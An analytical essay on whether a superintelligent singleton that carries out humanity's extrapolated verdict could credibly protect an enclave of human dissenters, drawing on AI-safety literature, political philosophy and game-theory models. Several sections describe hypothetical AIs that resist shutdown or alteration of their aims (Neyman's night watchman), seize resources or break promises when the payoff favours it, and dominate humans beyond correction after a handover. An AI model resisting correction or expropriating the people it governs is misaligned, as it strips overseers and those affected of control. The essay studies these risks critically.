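# When one superintelligent AI both carries out a verdict and protects the communities that refuse it

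## An AI that carries out a verdict and protects those who refuse it

Writers on the future of AI have proposed two different jobs for a very powerful AI. One is to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected for longer, and then to bring it about. The other is to keep the peace among communities that live by different rules. A single AI could do both, carrying out humanity's considered wishes across most of the universe it can reach while guarding a territory for the people who want no part of the result. Few writers have discussed this combination, so most of the arguments about it have to come from work on each job separately.

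The *verdict* is what the AI concludes humanity would want on reflection, and then carries out. *Dissenters* are people who refuse to live under the verdict. An *enclave* is a territory where dissenters keep their own resources and rules. The *guarantee* is the list of protections that come with an enclave, and the *guarantor* is whoever enforces them.

### Superintelligence and the singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006) as a machine whose general intellectual capabilities far exceed those of humans. He expected such a machine to drive rapid progress in every scientific and technological field, since it would do the research itself. He added that it could also surpass people in moral thinking, insofar as ethics is a matter of thinking well. That possibility makes it tempting to ask a machine for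 a verdict.

Bostrom also introduced the term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain. A world government could be a singleton, and so could one AI. It need not run everything, and could let many kinds of society exist within limits it sets. Superintelligence alone does not produce a singleton, because several systems of similar strength could hold one another in check. Dissenters are left without another protector only when one system has surpassed the rest.

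### How an AI could reach a verdict

The best-known method is *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 paper of that name proposed it as the starting goal for a superintelligence. The paper begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A without knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

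CEV applies the same step to everyone alive and takes it much further. The AI would model each mind in as much detail as it needed. It would predict what each person would want after learning more, thinking faster, becoming more like the person they wish to be, and growing up further with others. Then it would look for wishes these predicted people agree on. Yudkowsky used "distance" for how far the prediction departs from the present person. If the distance is short, people would accept their extrapolated wish as soon as someone explained it to them, but if it is long, they would find the wish incomprehensible.

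Agreement here is different from a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity might give way to a strong and clear one among 10%. He also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to start one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, says an AI should stop a runaway machine from killing people, since nearly everyone would want that, but should leave pizza toppings alone, since people would go on disagreeing about them. A small group that cares strongly about animals could protect them against an indifferent majority. Arbital treats CEV as far too hard a target for a first advanced AI, and suggests it for a second one, after a system with narrower tasks has dealt with the immediate danger.

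Such weighting helps a minority with strong feelings, but it gives that minority no rights. Yudkowsky saw a real possibility that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. When a questioner asked only for people to have power over themselves, Yudkowsky answered that this too would settle the structure of the future in advance. He thought a collective process could decide to become an individual one, but not the reverse. As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no before the AI starts for good. The *handover* is the point after which humans can no longer correct or replace the AI.

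CEV in its 2004 form therefore contains no enclave, but one could arise in two ways. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might include leaving dissenters alone, and Yudkowsky guessed that whatever replaced the starting design would have a bill of rights. Alternatively, the designers could add the enclave as an instruction separate from the verdict, which is the kind of tampering he warned against. Dissenters have reason to care which it is, because an enclave that is part of the verdict lasts only as long as the AI keeps reaching that verdict, while a separate instruction has to hold even where it conflicts with the verdict.

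### Why the verdict could favour digital minds

In Arbital's version, the extrapolation covers only people now alive, so digital minds would have no say in it. Living people might still conclude, on reflection, that digital minds should have most of the resources. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain how someone could reach this conclusion. They define a *super-beneficiary* as a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. The idea builds on the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains far more from any sacrifice other people make than they lose by it.

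Shulman and Bostrom list nine paths to such efficiency. Software is quick to copy wherever hardware is available, so population growth that takes humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. A digital mind might run thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than a brain, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Its pleasures might be stronger too. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution may have made human pains more intense than human pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end a person's chances of having children, while no single meal affects those chances as much. An engineer could design a mind without this imbalance. If well-being consists in satisfied preferences, the engineer could also build minds whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

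They write that, for a simple utilitarian, the existence of super-beneficiaries means humans ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful. Many moral theories reject this, but the problem does not depend on utilitarianism. If a fast-copying population had an equal claim to a universal basic income, the payment would fall below what a human needs to live on. If each digital mind had a vote, digital minds would soon control the system of property rights.

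*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't clearly distinguish one mind with an enormous claim from a crowd of minds whose ordinary claims add up. The distinction could change the verdict, because people who, on reflection, declined to add up small benefits across many individuals might still owe a great deal to one extraordinary mind but much less to the crowd. Here, *digital beneficiaries* means any digital minds that would receive resources under the verdict, whichever kind of claim they have.

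Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian would rate this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make the total much larger.

### Why some people would refuse

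Some people would still object to the verdict even if they received a generous share. Yudkowsky thought it certain that something about the far future would horrify people alive today, however well things went, just as modern America would have horrified many Americans of 1800. He also denied that CEV has any moral authority, and said he would not be obliged to change his opinions if he disagreed with its results. Between humans, he treated "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" as settling the matter. An AI carrying out CEV would have more latitude, and he guessed that it would do harm by arguing with people or even by showing them its reasoning. A dissenter might therefore face the outcome without hearing the case for it.

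Other people might hear the case, find no fault in it, and still refuse. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) considers an environmentalist who cares about preserving nature and has no interest in whether some other aim is morally superior. Someone else might dislike that reflection removes inconsistencies in their moral views that they were content to live with. Bentham's Bulldog finds neither position a good reason to keep AIs from making the most important decisions. But the question of an enclave arises as long as some people hold such views, and it seems very likely that some would.

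### Three designs with a central protector

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) imagined a wizard who reveals an empty chain of islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Each community writes its own charter and may be as strict or as permissive as its founders like. A central government called UniGov stops communities from invading one another, polluting one another's environment, or broadcasting unwanted media at their neighbours. It also guarantees individuals the right to leave. In Alexander's example, a daughter in a conservative Christian community turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket to somewhere that suits her, and UniGov will destroy the city if anyone there tries to stop her. Because children may not know they can leave, every child must take a UniGov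 class about the other communities.

Archipelago has no verdict. Alexander argues that rival ways of life can coexist only under a neutral principle that lets no philosophy judge the others. The wizard could have struck down aggressors himself, but he preferred to have the communities build a government, UniGov, which protects them with an army to which they all contribute. Dissenters under a singleton would instead rely on the singleton for protection, as the communities would have relied on the wizard if he had defended them himself.

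In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Eric Neyman (2025) gives the protector's job to an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The name comes from the "night-watchman state" of political theory, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and preserves its own monopoly on force. Neyman imagines countries such as the United States and China racing to build superintelligence, and suggests that they agree on one system with the narrow task of keeping world peace. It would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary crime to national governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would first warn Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the ASI would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

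The night watchman would enforce all of this itself. It would also stop or audit any training run that might produce a competing superintelligence, and it would resist attempts to shut it down or alter its aims, except through procedures its builders had agreed on in advance. Neyman includes rules for interpreting and amending its duties, and sketches versions with several AIs. The design lacks a verdict, since the night watchman would not decide how to allocate the universe. Neyman hopes that people will settle such questions later, when they are wiser and more secure.

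Bentham's Bulldog does propose dividing the universe, as part of a case for giving power to AIs whose values change through reflection. Humans would get "unfettered control over the solar system" and a large slice of resources, and the AIs would direct the rest of the cosmos toward whatever they judge morally most important. Bentham's Bulldog expects humans to give up little they care about, because distant resources take a very long time to reach and common-sense morality is mostly concerned with Earth and its surroundings. The exception would be if the AIs used space for something people would find ghastly, such as giant torture chambers.

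Whether the solar-system deal contains a verdict depends on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, the AIs are to follow them, and what humanity would want matters only indirectly, through the claim that ideally reflective people would care about the same things. If there are none, the deal contains a verdict in the full sense, because the AIs are to act as a parliament of the moral theories that ideally reflective humans would reach, with each theory's influence proportional to its support.

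Bentham's Bulldog doesn't say who would enforce the deal. Presumably the AIs would, since they would control nearly everything outside the solar system. They would also have to tolerate what humans did inside it. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the compromise leaves room for serious moral error there, but accepts this in exchange for good values everywhere else.

Neyman's night watchman might not honour such a deal if people made it early. Neyman imagines England in 1700 giving the other major powers its parts of Canada in exchange for all of the Milky Way except Earth. He calls that treaty illegitimate because the signatories could not speak for later generations and did not understand how much they were giving up. Both objections also apply to people who trade away the cosmos soon after superintelligence arrives, although Neyman was writing about rival countries and did not consider a verdict.

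### An invented enclave

**Example – One million dissenters**

*This case is invented, and the numbers are round for convenience.*

An AI has become a singleton. It concludes that humanity would, on reflection, want digital beneficiaries to receive nearly everything, and begins to carry out that verdict. One million people refuse to live under it, and the AI grants them an enclave with a continuous 10 gigawatts of power, or 10 kilowatts per person. The residents make their own laws and are free to leave, and outsiders may enter only with the enclave's consent. The AI enforces these protections and runs everything outside the enclave.

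The same power could support digital minds instead. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the 10 gigawatts that support one million dissenters could support 120 million digital minds. An AI that took the verdict seriously would therefore have a continuing moral reason to want the power back.

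The right of exit creates a different problem. If the enclave's rulers locked the gates, the AI would have to get the residents out, as UniGov does in Alexander's story, because nobody else could. To guarantee exit, the AI must therefore keep the means of entering a territory whose borders it has promised to respect.

Alexander's communities could, in principle, stop sending soldiers to UniGov. The powers that build Neyman's night watchman can bargain over its duties before they switch it on. After the handover, the one million dissenters can do neither. Shulman and Bostrom saw the same problem in their own compromise. They thought it was easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well, but much harder to keep one side from trampling the other afterwards. The dissenters have the AI's promise, but once the AI has no equal, only the AI can enforce it, which leaves open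 what would make the AI keep it.

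## What it means to depend on a single enforcer

People in an ordinary country rely on the police for protection against burglars. If the police rob them instead, they can go to a court, a newspaper or another branch of government. The dissenters in the invented enclave have only the AI to protect them, both from other people and from the AI itself. *Enforcement dependence* means having protections that only the guarantor can enforce, including against itself. A small country can rely on a large ally's army to keep invaders out without being in this condition, because it can look for other help if the ally turns on it.

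### The argument in four steps

The argument that follows applies to an AI some points that political philosophers have long made about human rulers.

1. Only the guarantor can protect the enclave.
2. The guarantor has aims that the enclave's resources would serve.
3. Nobody can punish the guarantor for a breach.
4. So the guarantee is worth only as much as the guarantor's continuing disposition to honour it.

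Step 1 is close to true by definition. A singleton, as Bostrom describes it, can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and an enclave able to fight off the AI would be such a threat. The AI could also have far more energy. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and an AI that captured one billionth of that would have some 38 million times as much power as the enclave, which runs on 10 gigawatts. Residents could not stop a breach, but they could make it less convenient by running their own generators. The AI would then have to cross the border to ruin them, whereas it could just cut the supply if their electricity came through a cable from outside.

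Step 2 is less certain. An AI that values total welfare without limit has a reason to want the enclave's power, which could support another 120 million digital minds, however many already exist. An AI that cares mainly about the share of its resources put to good use would lose little by going without that power. If humanity's considered wishes include leaving dissenters alone, the AI's aims favour the enclave on balance, though the power would still serve some of those aims. An AI may also want to interfere for reasons other than resources. If it cares about everyone's welfare, it may object to how some residents bring up their children.

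Step 3 holds after the handover for as long as the AI has no equal. Punishing a breach means making the AI worse off for it, and the residents control nothing the AI needs. Digital beneficiaries might object on the dissenters' behalf, but they live in places the AI runs. Game theorists have studied less direct ways of restraining a stronger party, and some may apply here. Someone would also have to notice the breach, which depends on what evidence the dissenters can get.

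The conclusion follows from steps 1 and 3 alone. If nobody else can protect the enclave and nobody can punish a breach, the enclave survives because the AI is disposed to leave it alone, whether out of principle, affection or indifference. Step 2 explains why that disposition might come under strain.

The guarantee could still be very valuable, since an AI with a perfectly steady disposition would be a better protector than any human government. But even a small yearly risk of failure adds up over long periods. If the AI has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of abandoning the guarantee every year, the enclave's chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the enclave has a 99.9% chance of lasting a thousand years, but only about a 37% chance of lasting a million.

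### Hobbes and Locke on a ruler without a judge

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes addressed the same problem in *Leviathan*, which he published in 1651 after years of civil war. In its chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, people agree with one another to accept a common ruler, the sovereign, and to treat whatever he does as their own act. The sovereign isn't a party to this agreement, so he can't break it.

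Hobbes also thought that promises a sovereign made to his subjects before taking power would be void. If one subject complained of a breach and another denied it, no judge could settle the matter, and they would have to fight it out. Covenants, he wrote, are "but words and breath", with no force except what they get from the public sword, which the sovereign controls.

Unlike this sovereign, the AI makes the dissenters a promise, which it could break. The rest of Hobbes's reasoning fits the enclave well, and some of it is harsher than anything in the recent proposals. Hobbes wrote that someone who votes against the sovereign must still accept him or remain in the condition of war, where anyone may destroy him without injustice. If a sovereign grants away an essential power, such as command of the army or the right to judge disputes, the grant is void unless he explicitly gives up sovereignty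 itself. Hobbes added that the right to judge is useless to a sovereign who has handed over the army, because he can no longer execute the laws. By the same reasoning, the AI could let the dissenters set up a court to hear complaints against it, but the court could not enforce its judgments.

Hobbes accepted an unchecked ruler because he thought civil war far worse than anything a ruler was likely to do. John Locke drew the opposite conclusion in the *Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690). He argued that people belong to one civil society only if they can all appeal to a common judge. An absolute prince makes the laws and also carries them out, so his subjects have nobody to appeal to against him. They and the prince remain in the state of nature, Locke's term for life without a common authority. In one way the subjects are worse off than other people in that state, because the prince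 doesn't let them judge their own rights and defend them as best they can.

Locke mocked the idea that people would accept such a ruler to get protection from one another. He wrote that they would be taking care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". The enclave's residents would be in much the same position. The AI would protect them from outsiders and from any local ruler who locked the gates, but they would have no protection from the AI.

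Locke expected flattery and impunity to make a bad man worse on a throne, but an AI might not have this weakness. He also explained that even a selfish prince keeps order among his subjects because he profits from them, just as an owner keeps working animals from hurting one another. Dissenters bring the AI no profit, so their protection would have to come from its values or from some other advantage it sees in keeping its word.

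### Why the remedies for human states need people

In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995), the political scientist Barry Weingast restated the problem for modern states. A state strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to seize it, which he called the fundamental political dilemma. He argued that markets thrive only where political institutions credibly commit the state to honouring economic and political rights. He credited federalism, which divides power between levels of government, with much of this success in eighteenth-century England, the nineteenth-century United States and China in the fifteen years before he wrote.

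Weingast had earlier studied the English case with the economist Douglass North. In a passage that PolicyEd reproduces, they compare two ways a ruler can make a commitment believable. The ruler can build a record of responsible behaviour or submit to rules that leave no room for breaking the commitment. They wrote that they had very seldom seen a ruler succeed by good behaviour alone, largely because the need for money eventually drove rulers to break their agreements. In their account, England succeeded after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 because Parliament gained a central role alongside the Crown and judges became independent of the Crown.

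An AI without equals has no equivalent of Parliament to check it, so it can offer only good behaviour. It might behave better than kings did, since an AI that controls nearly everything is unlikely to run short of money. But the verdict gives the AI a permanent use for the enclave's power, whereas kings needed money only at times.

Human institutions can restrain a ruler because the ruler needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and taxpayers to pay for both, and any of them may refuse. Even Hobbes relied on this dependence when he tried to reassure his readers. He argued that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, "in whose vigour consisteth their own strength and glory".

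Before the handover, people may still supply an AI with chips, electricity and repairs, and they could hurt it by refusing to cooperate. After the handover, an AI that runs its own machines and makes its own replacements needs nothing from anyone. If all one million dissenters went on strike, nothing outside the enclave would change. If they all died, the AI would gain 10 gigawatts. The right to leave puts no pressure on the AI either. When taxpayers emigrate, one state loses revenue and another gains it, but a dissenter who leaves the enclave enters territory that the AI also runs.

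### Unreliable, unbelievable or dominating

The dissenters' situation gives them grounds for three complaints, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The promise may be unreliable. A promise is *reliable* if the AI will keep it, whatever anyone believes. If the AI is going to take back the 10 gigawatts in 300 years, the promise is unreliable even if every resident trusts it.

The AI may also be reliable but not credible. Suppose it will always keep its word, but the residents have no good way of knowing this. They then lack a *credible commitment*, a promise they have good reason to believe the AI will keep even when breaking it would benefit the AI. Even if the AI never harms them, they may put off building anything meant to last, just as people hesitate to invest where the state might confiscate the proceeds. Some people who dislike the verdict may also accept it because they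 don't trust the AI to protect those who refuse.

Finally, even if the promise is both reliable and credible, the dissenters might still object that they live at another's discretion. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they judge them. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's definition to superintelligence.

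On this view, one party can dominate another without ever using its power. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that people can live mostly uninterrupted lives and still be unfree, because they are unconditionally subject to someone else's jurisdiction. Residents of a peaceful, well-supplied enclave would be in this position.

Sparrow compares people living under a friendly AI to the pets of kind owners, which are still pets. He grants that such an AI might ask people what they want and listen to the answer. But he thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can check it when its reasons fail to convince them, ultimately by overthrowing it. He admits that an AI that will never want to harm anyone pushes republican ideas about liberty (Pettit's tradition) to their limits, but concludes that people would still be unfree if the AI could harm them should it ever want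 to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for the AI to act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would count against God, since even a perfectly good God could interfere in people's lives and people could not overthrow him. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore want God not to exist. Luck also questions Sparrow's suggestion that an AI with hardwired limits on its desires might not count as an agent, because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

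Luck's comparison gives some reason to think that domination by a friendly AI might be bearable, but it doesn't show that there is no domination. Dissenters may mind it more than others do, since many refused the verdict so that they could live by their own judgement. But the enclave doesn't cause the domination, because people who accept the verdict live under the same power. Without an enclave, dissenters would be just as dominated and less protected.

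The promise would be more reliable if the AI had better values and more credible if there were better evidence of those values, but neither change would give the residents any control over the AI. Sparrow's objection would stand until someone had the power to restrain the AI or its design made it unable to break the promise.

### Rost's six conditions

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) offers a fuller test of whether a superintelligence should hold authority over people. He lists six conditions and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of them. He applies each condition first to a human institution that is more capable than its overseers, but not vastly so, and then to a superintelligence.

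| Condition | What it requires | Human institution | Rost's finding for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible right to rule, with reasons that citizens can assess | A proprietary risk score in Wisconsin criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to an overseer, and sanctions | Central banks | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
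| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | The governed can contest and constrain its decisions | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' objections to draft EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
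| Resilience | The wider system survives if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

In the human cases, such authority is normally tolerable because other people can check it or end it. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can question its leaders and eventually replace them, so other checks remain when one is weak. Roman dictators held full power in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost points out that a dictator lived in a community that expected him to step down and could enforce that expectation.

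Rost chose favourable terms for the superintelligence. It has a limited task, such as checking compliance with treaties, and lower levels of government keep all other powers. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and they must periodically reauthorise it. Rost also assumes that it is trying to do its job. He finds that it still fails all six conditions, four because of the gap in ability itself and two because of today's technical limits. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination also stop working as separate checks, because each depends on overseers who can judge the AI for themselves. When the overseers lose that ability, all three weaken together.

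Rost anticipates the objection that a test drawn from democratic theory was bound to reject a superintelligence. He replies that the same test gives varied results for human institutions. That fairly defends using the test to compare human institutions, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could ever have passed. Rost partly concedes this when he allows that some failures may expose limits in the theory.

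Rost doesn't discuss enclaves, but his conditions are easy to apply to one guarded by an AI. Such an enclave lacks two of his favourable terms, because after the handover nobody can override the AI or refuse to reauthorise it. It therefore fails by definition on corrigibility, a condition Rost had left some hope of meeting. It fails on accountability because the AI faces no sanction for refusing to explain itself, and on non-domination for the reasons Sparrow gives. It also fails on resilience, because no other institution would protect the residents if the AI's values changed or its systems broke down.

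Legitimacy is harder to judge. The verdict may rest on reasoning that no human can follow, but the guarantee is much simpler, and residents can see whether the electricity arrives. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if its directives help people do what they already have reason to do. People could judge this from the authority's record without understanding its reasoning. This approach suits an enclave with a few plain terms better than it suits most arrangements. But Rost warns that a superintelligence could shape the measures people use to judge its record. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that an AI system is extremely unlikely ever to be a justified authority, partly because its rule seems inconsistent with collective self-determination.

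The enclave does best on subsidiarity, at least formally, because the residents make their own laws. But Rost describes three ways a more capable authority tends to expand, all of which could happen here. Lower governments may hand over more tasks because the authority does them better, as residents might ask the AI to run their hospitals. The authority may also step in during a crisis, and an AI that entered the enclave to stop an epidemic might stay. Finally, it may expand where the boundaries of its role are unclear. The AI has to protect the right of exit, for example, and could decide that this includes inspecting schools to make sure children know they can leave. Rost proposes an independent body to rule on unclear boundaries. The enclave could set one up, but only the AI could enforce its rulings.

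## When self-interest would make the AI keep its promise

An AI that values the guarantee for its own sake needs no further reason to honour it. An AI that keeps promises only out of self-interest might still leave the dissenters alone if it would lose enough by breaking its promise. A simple model shows how large that loss would have to be.

### The price of a breach

The model divides the future into equal periods, such as years. The enclave gives the AI a benefit v in every period that the AI leaves it alone, perhaps through the residents' work. If the AI seizes the enclave, it gets r in every period for ever, because the power that ran the enclave now runs something else. Breaking the promise also brings a one-time loss of c. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, describes the AI's patience. A benefit due next period counts d times as much as the same benefit now. At d = 0.9, one unit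 per period for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units today, and at d = 0.99 it is worth 100.

Keeping the promise is therefore worth v/(1 − d), and breaking it is worth r/(1 − d) − c. The AI keeps its promise only if

c ≥ (r − v)/(1 − d).

If r = 3 and v = 1, the AI gains 2 per period from seizing the enclave, and a penalty has to outweigh that gain.

| Discount factor | One-off penalty needed | Penalty needed if it recurs every period |
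|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 2 |

A more patient AI is harder to restrain here, because the penalty happens only once while the gain lasts forever. An AI that did not discount the future at all would accept any finite one-off penalty. A permanent loss of 2 per period would deter it, however patient it was.

The enclave's small size protects it less than it seems to. An AI with a whole star at its disposal might not bother to take 10 gigawatts if the effort outweighed the gain. But at d = 0.99 the AI would value the power at a hundred times what it would gain from it in a year, so even a trivial yearly gain could justify the effort.

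The AI can also reconsider its promise later. Suppose d = 0.9 and the penalty for a breach is 25, which is enough to make the AI keep its promise at first. If better technology then raises r from 3 to 4, the required penalty rises to 30 and the AI breaks its promise. The dissenters therefore need the penalty to be large enough in every future period.

### Why patience can also protect people

The economist Henry Thompson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about patience. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants, for example, to make as many paperclips as possible. To make them, it needs zinc, which humans own and produce.

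In the first version of the model, a government can punish theft. The AI trades for zinc instead of stealing it if it expects punishment, and it expects punishment only if punishing it would harm humans less than tolerating the theft. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time. In the second version, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has rivals, and people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. Taking all the zinc would drive production away, so a patient AI takes only some of the zinc.

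In the third version people have nowhere to go. If the AI takes everything, it gets S in the first period. People then have little reason to produce, and its income falls to s in every later period. If it taxes them instead, it gets T in every period, which is less than S but more than s. It prefers taxing to stealing if

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With invented values of S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI taxes whenever d is at least 0.5. It never pays for the zinc, because taxing is always cheaper. But people survive under what Thompson calls a rational autocrat. He expects a digital AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people produce more.

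Thompson's last version gives the AI only one opportunity to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on and demanding payment in advance for anything more. The AI pays if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. For example, if it gets a payoff of 5 from zinc it has bought and 4 from ignoring people and doing something else, it pays if it values zinc delivered later at least 80% as much as zinc delivered now.

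Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. The enclave meets the first two conditions after the handover, since nobody can punish the AI and residents who leave only enter other territory it runs. On Thompson's account, a patient AI should still spare the residents.

The simple model gives a different answer because it assumes a different effect of theft. One formula covers both cases. If the AI gets T per period from restraint, S in the period of the breach and s in every period after that, it keeps its promise when

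T ≥ (1 − d)S + ds.

As d approaches 1, the first term on the right disappears, so a patient AI compares T with s and chooses whichever arrangement yields more in the long run. Thompson assumes that s is smaller than T, because robbed people stop producing. In the enclave s could easily be larger, because the AI would take the power that the residents live on and use it for something the AI values more.

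Much therefore depends on whether the AI wants what people produce or what they consume. Thompson's AI wants their output, so it has to keep them alive and motivated. An AI that carries out the verdict wants the 10 gigawatts the residents use, so they are an obstacle to it. Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people only through side effects such as pollution, and suggests that people might pay it to stop. Dissenters could pay the AI only if they had something it wanted and could not take.

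### What the dissenters could sell

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that trade could keep the peace between humans and AIs. Salib discusses their paper in an interview with Filan (2025), *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. They think that humans and AIs with conflicting goals will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

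Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They expect little from giving AIs only a right not to be harmed, like the one many countries give to some animals. Economic rights would let humans and AIs make many small trades over a long time, which together would be worth far more than winning a war. They compare this with the way economic ties discourage war between countries.

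Their proposal applies mainly before the handover, when humans still have rights to offer. Afterwards the AI needs nobody's permission to own things. An obvious objection is that an AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people seems to have no reason to hire them.

Salib and Goldstein reply that trade depends on comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up least by doing a job, even if someone else could do it better. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any human, but the chips it used for maintenance could not be used to look for primes. It might therefore offer humans something in exchange for looking after the servers, perhaps a vaccine that takes few of its resources to make and is worth a great deal to them. Thompson uses the same reasoning to explain why a superintelligence would leave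 zinc production to people.

Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain by trading instead of ignoring each other, but not that the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking. It also puts no lower limit on wages. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. A comment on another post there, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, goes further and argues that if AIs can replace humans using fewer physical resources, it makes more sense to spend the resources that keep humans alive on running more AIs.

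This condition would be hard to meet in the invented enclave. Each resident would have to be worth more to the AI than the 120 digital minds that could run on the power that resident uses. The digital beneficiaries might want something only humans can provide, such as live theatre with human actors. But people who accepted the verdict could provide it too, without asking for an enclave.

Salib and Goldstein accept that profitable trade might one day end, though they expect it to last much longer than their critics assume. They think much depends on which resource the AI runs short of. People might do well if the AI lacked computing power and could get energy from space almost as cheaply as on Earth, but they might be doomed if covering the whole planet with solar panels were by far its cheapest way to get energy.

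If the AI could get energy more easily elsewhere, it would delay taking the dissenters' energy. That would not permanently protect them from an AI that values total welfare without limit.

### Resisting together

If the dissenters cannot make the enclave profitable for the AI, they might try to ensure that breaking its promise would harm its interests. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) explains how citizens do this to human rulers. He argues that limits on a state have to be self-enforcing, meaning that officials must find it in their own interest to respect them. Citizens can create that interest by resisting together, which Weingast treats as a coordination problem.

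In the basic game, a ruler decides whether to violate the rights of two groups. Each group then decides whether to resist or give in, without knowing what the other will do. The ruler can stay in power with the support of one group, but not if both resist.

Suppose each of the two groups has 10 units, the ruler tries to take 4 from each, and a group that resists loses 1 by doing so. If both resist, the ruler fails and each group ends up with 9. If neither resists, each has 6. A group that resists alone loses both the 4 and the 1, and ends up with 5. Each group should therefore resist if it expects the other to, and give in otherwise. The ruler holds back only if he expects both to resist.

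A ruler could rob one group and share the proceeds with the other. Weingast thought that citizens would find it hard to overcome this difference in interests without something to coordinate them. A well-known list of rights can help, because everyone then knows which acts call for resistance. Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, develop this into an account of law without a central enforcer, in which ordinary people punish wrongdoers by refusing to cooperate with them or by damaging their reputations. This requires a shared standard of what deserves punishment. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that widely known human rights laws can affect what each government administrator expects the others to do when the government asks them to violate someone's rights.

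The guarantee could give the dissenters such a standard. If the AI cut off the electricity, all one million residents would know that it had broken its word. But joint resistance needs some chance of success. If the AI wins anyway, two groups that resist together each lose the 4 units plus the 1 unit they give up by resisting, so each ends up with 5 instead of 6. Each does better by giving in, whatever the other does, and the AI knows it. If joint resistance succeeds with probability p, it is worthwhile only when 4p is greater than 1, so p has to be above 25%. Against a singleton, p would be close to zero, and a singleton with its own machines has no administrators who might refuse an order.

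The residents could still threaten to wreck their generators before the AI reached them. The AI would then have to build new ones and go without the power in the meantime. With r = 3, v = 1 and d = 0.99, the damage would have to be worth 200, or a hundred years of the AI's gain, to deter the AI. The residents would also lose their own electricity, so the AI might doubt they would do it.

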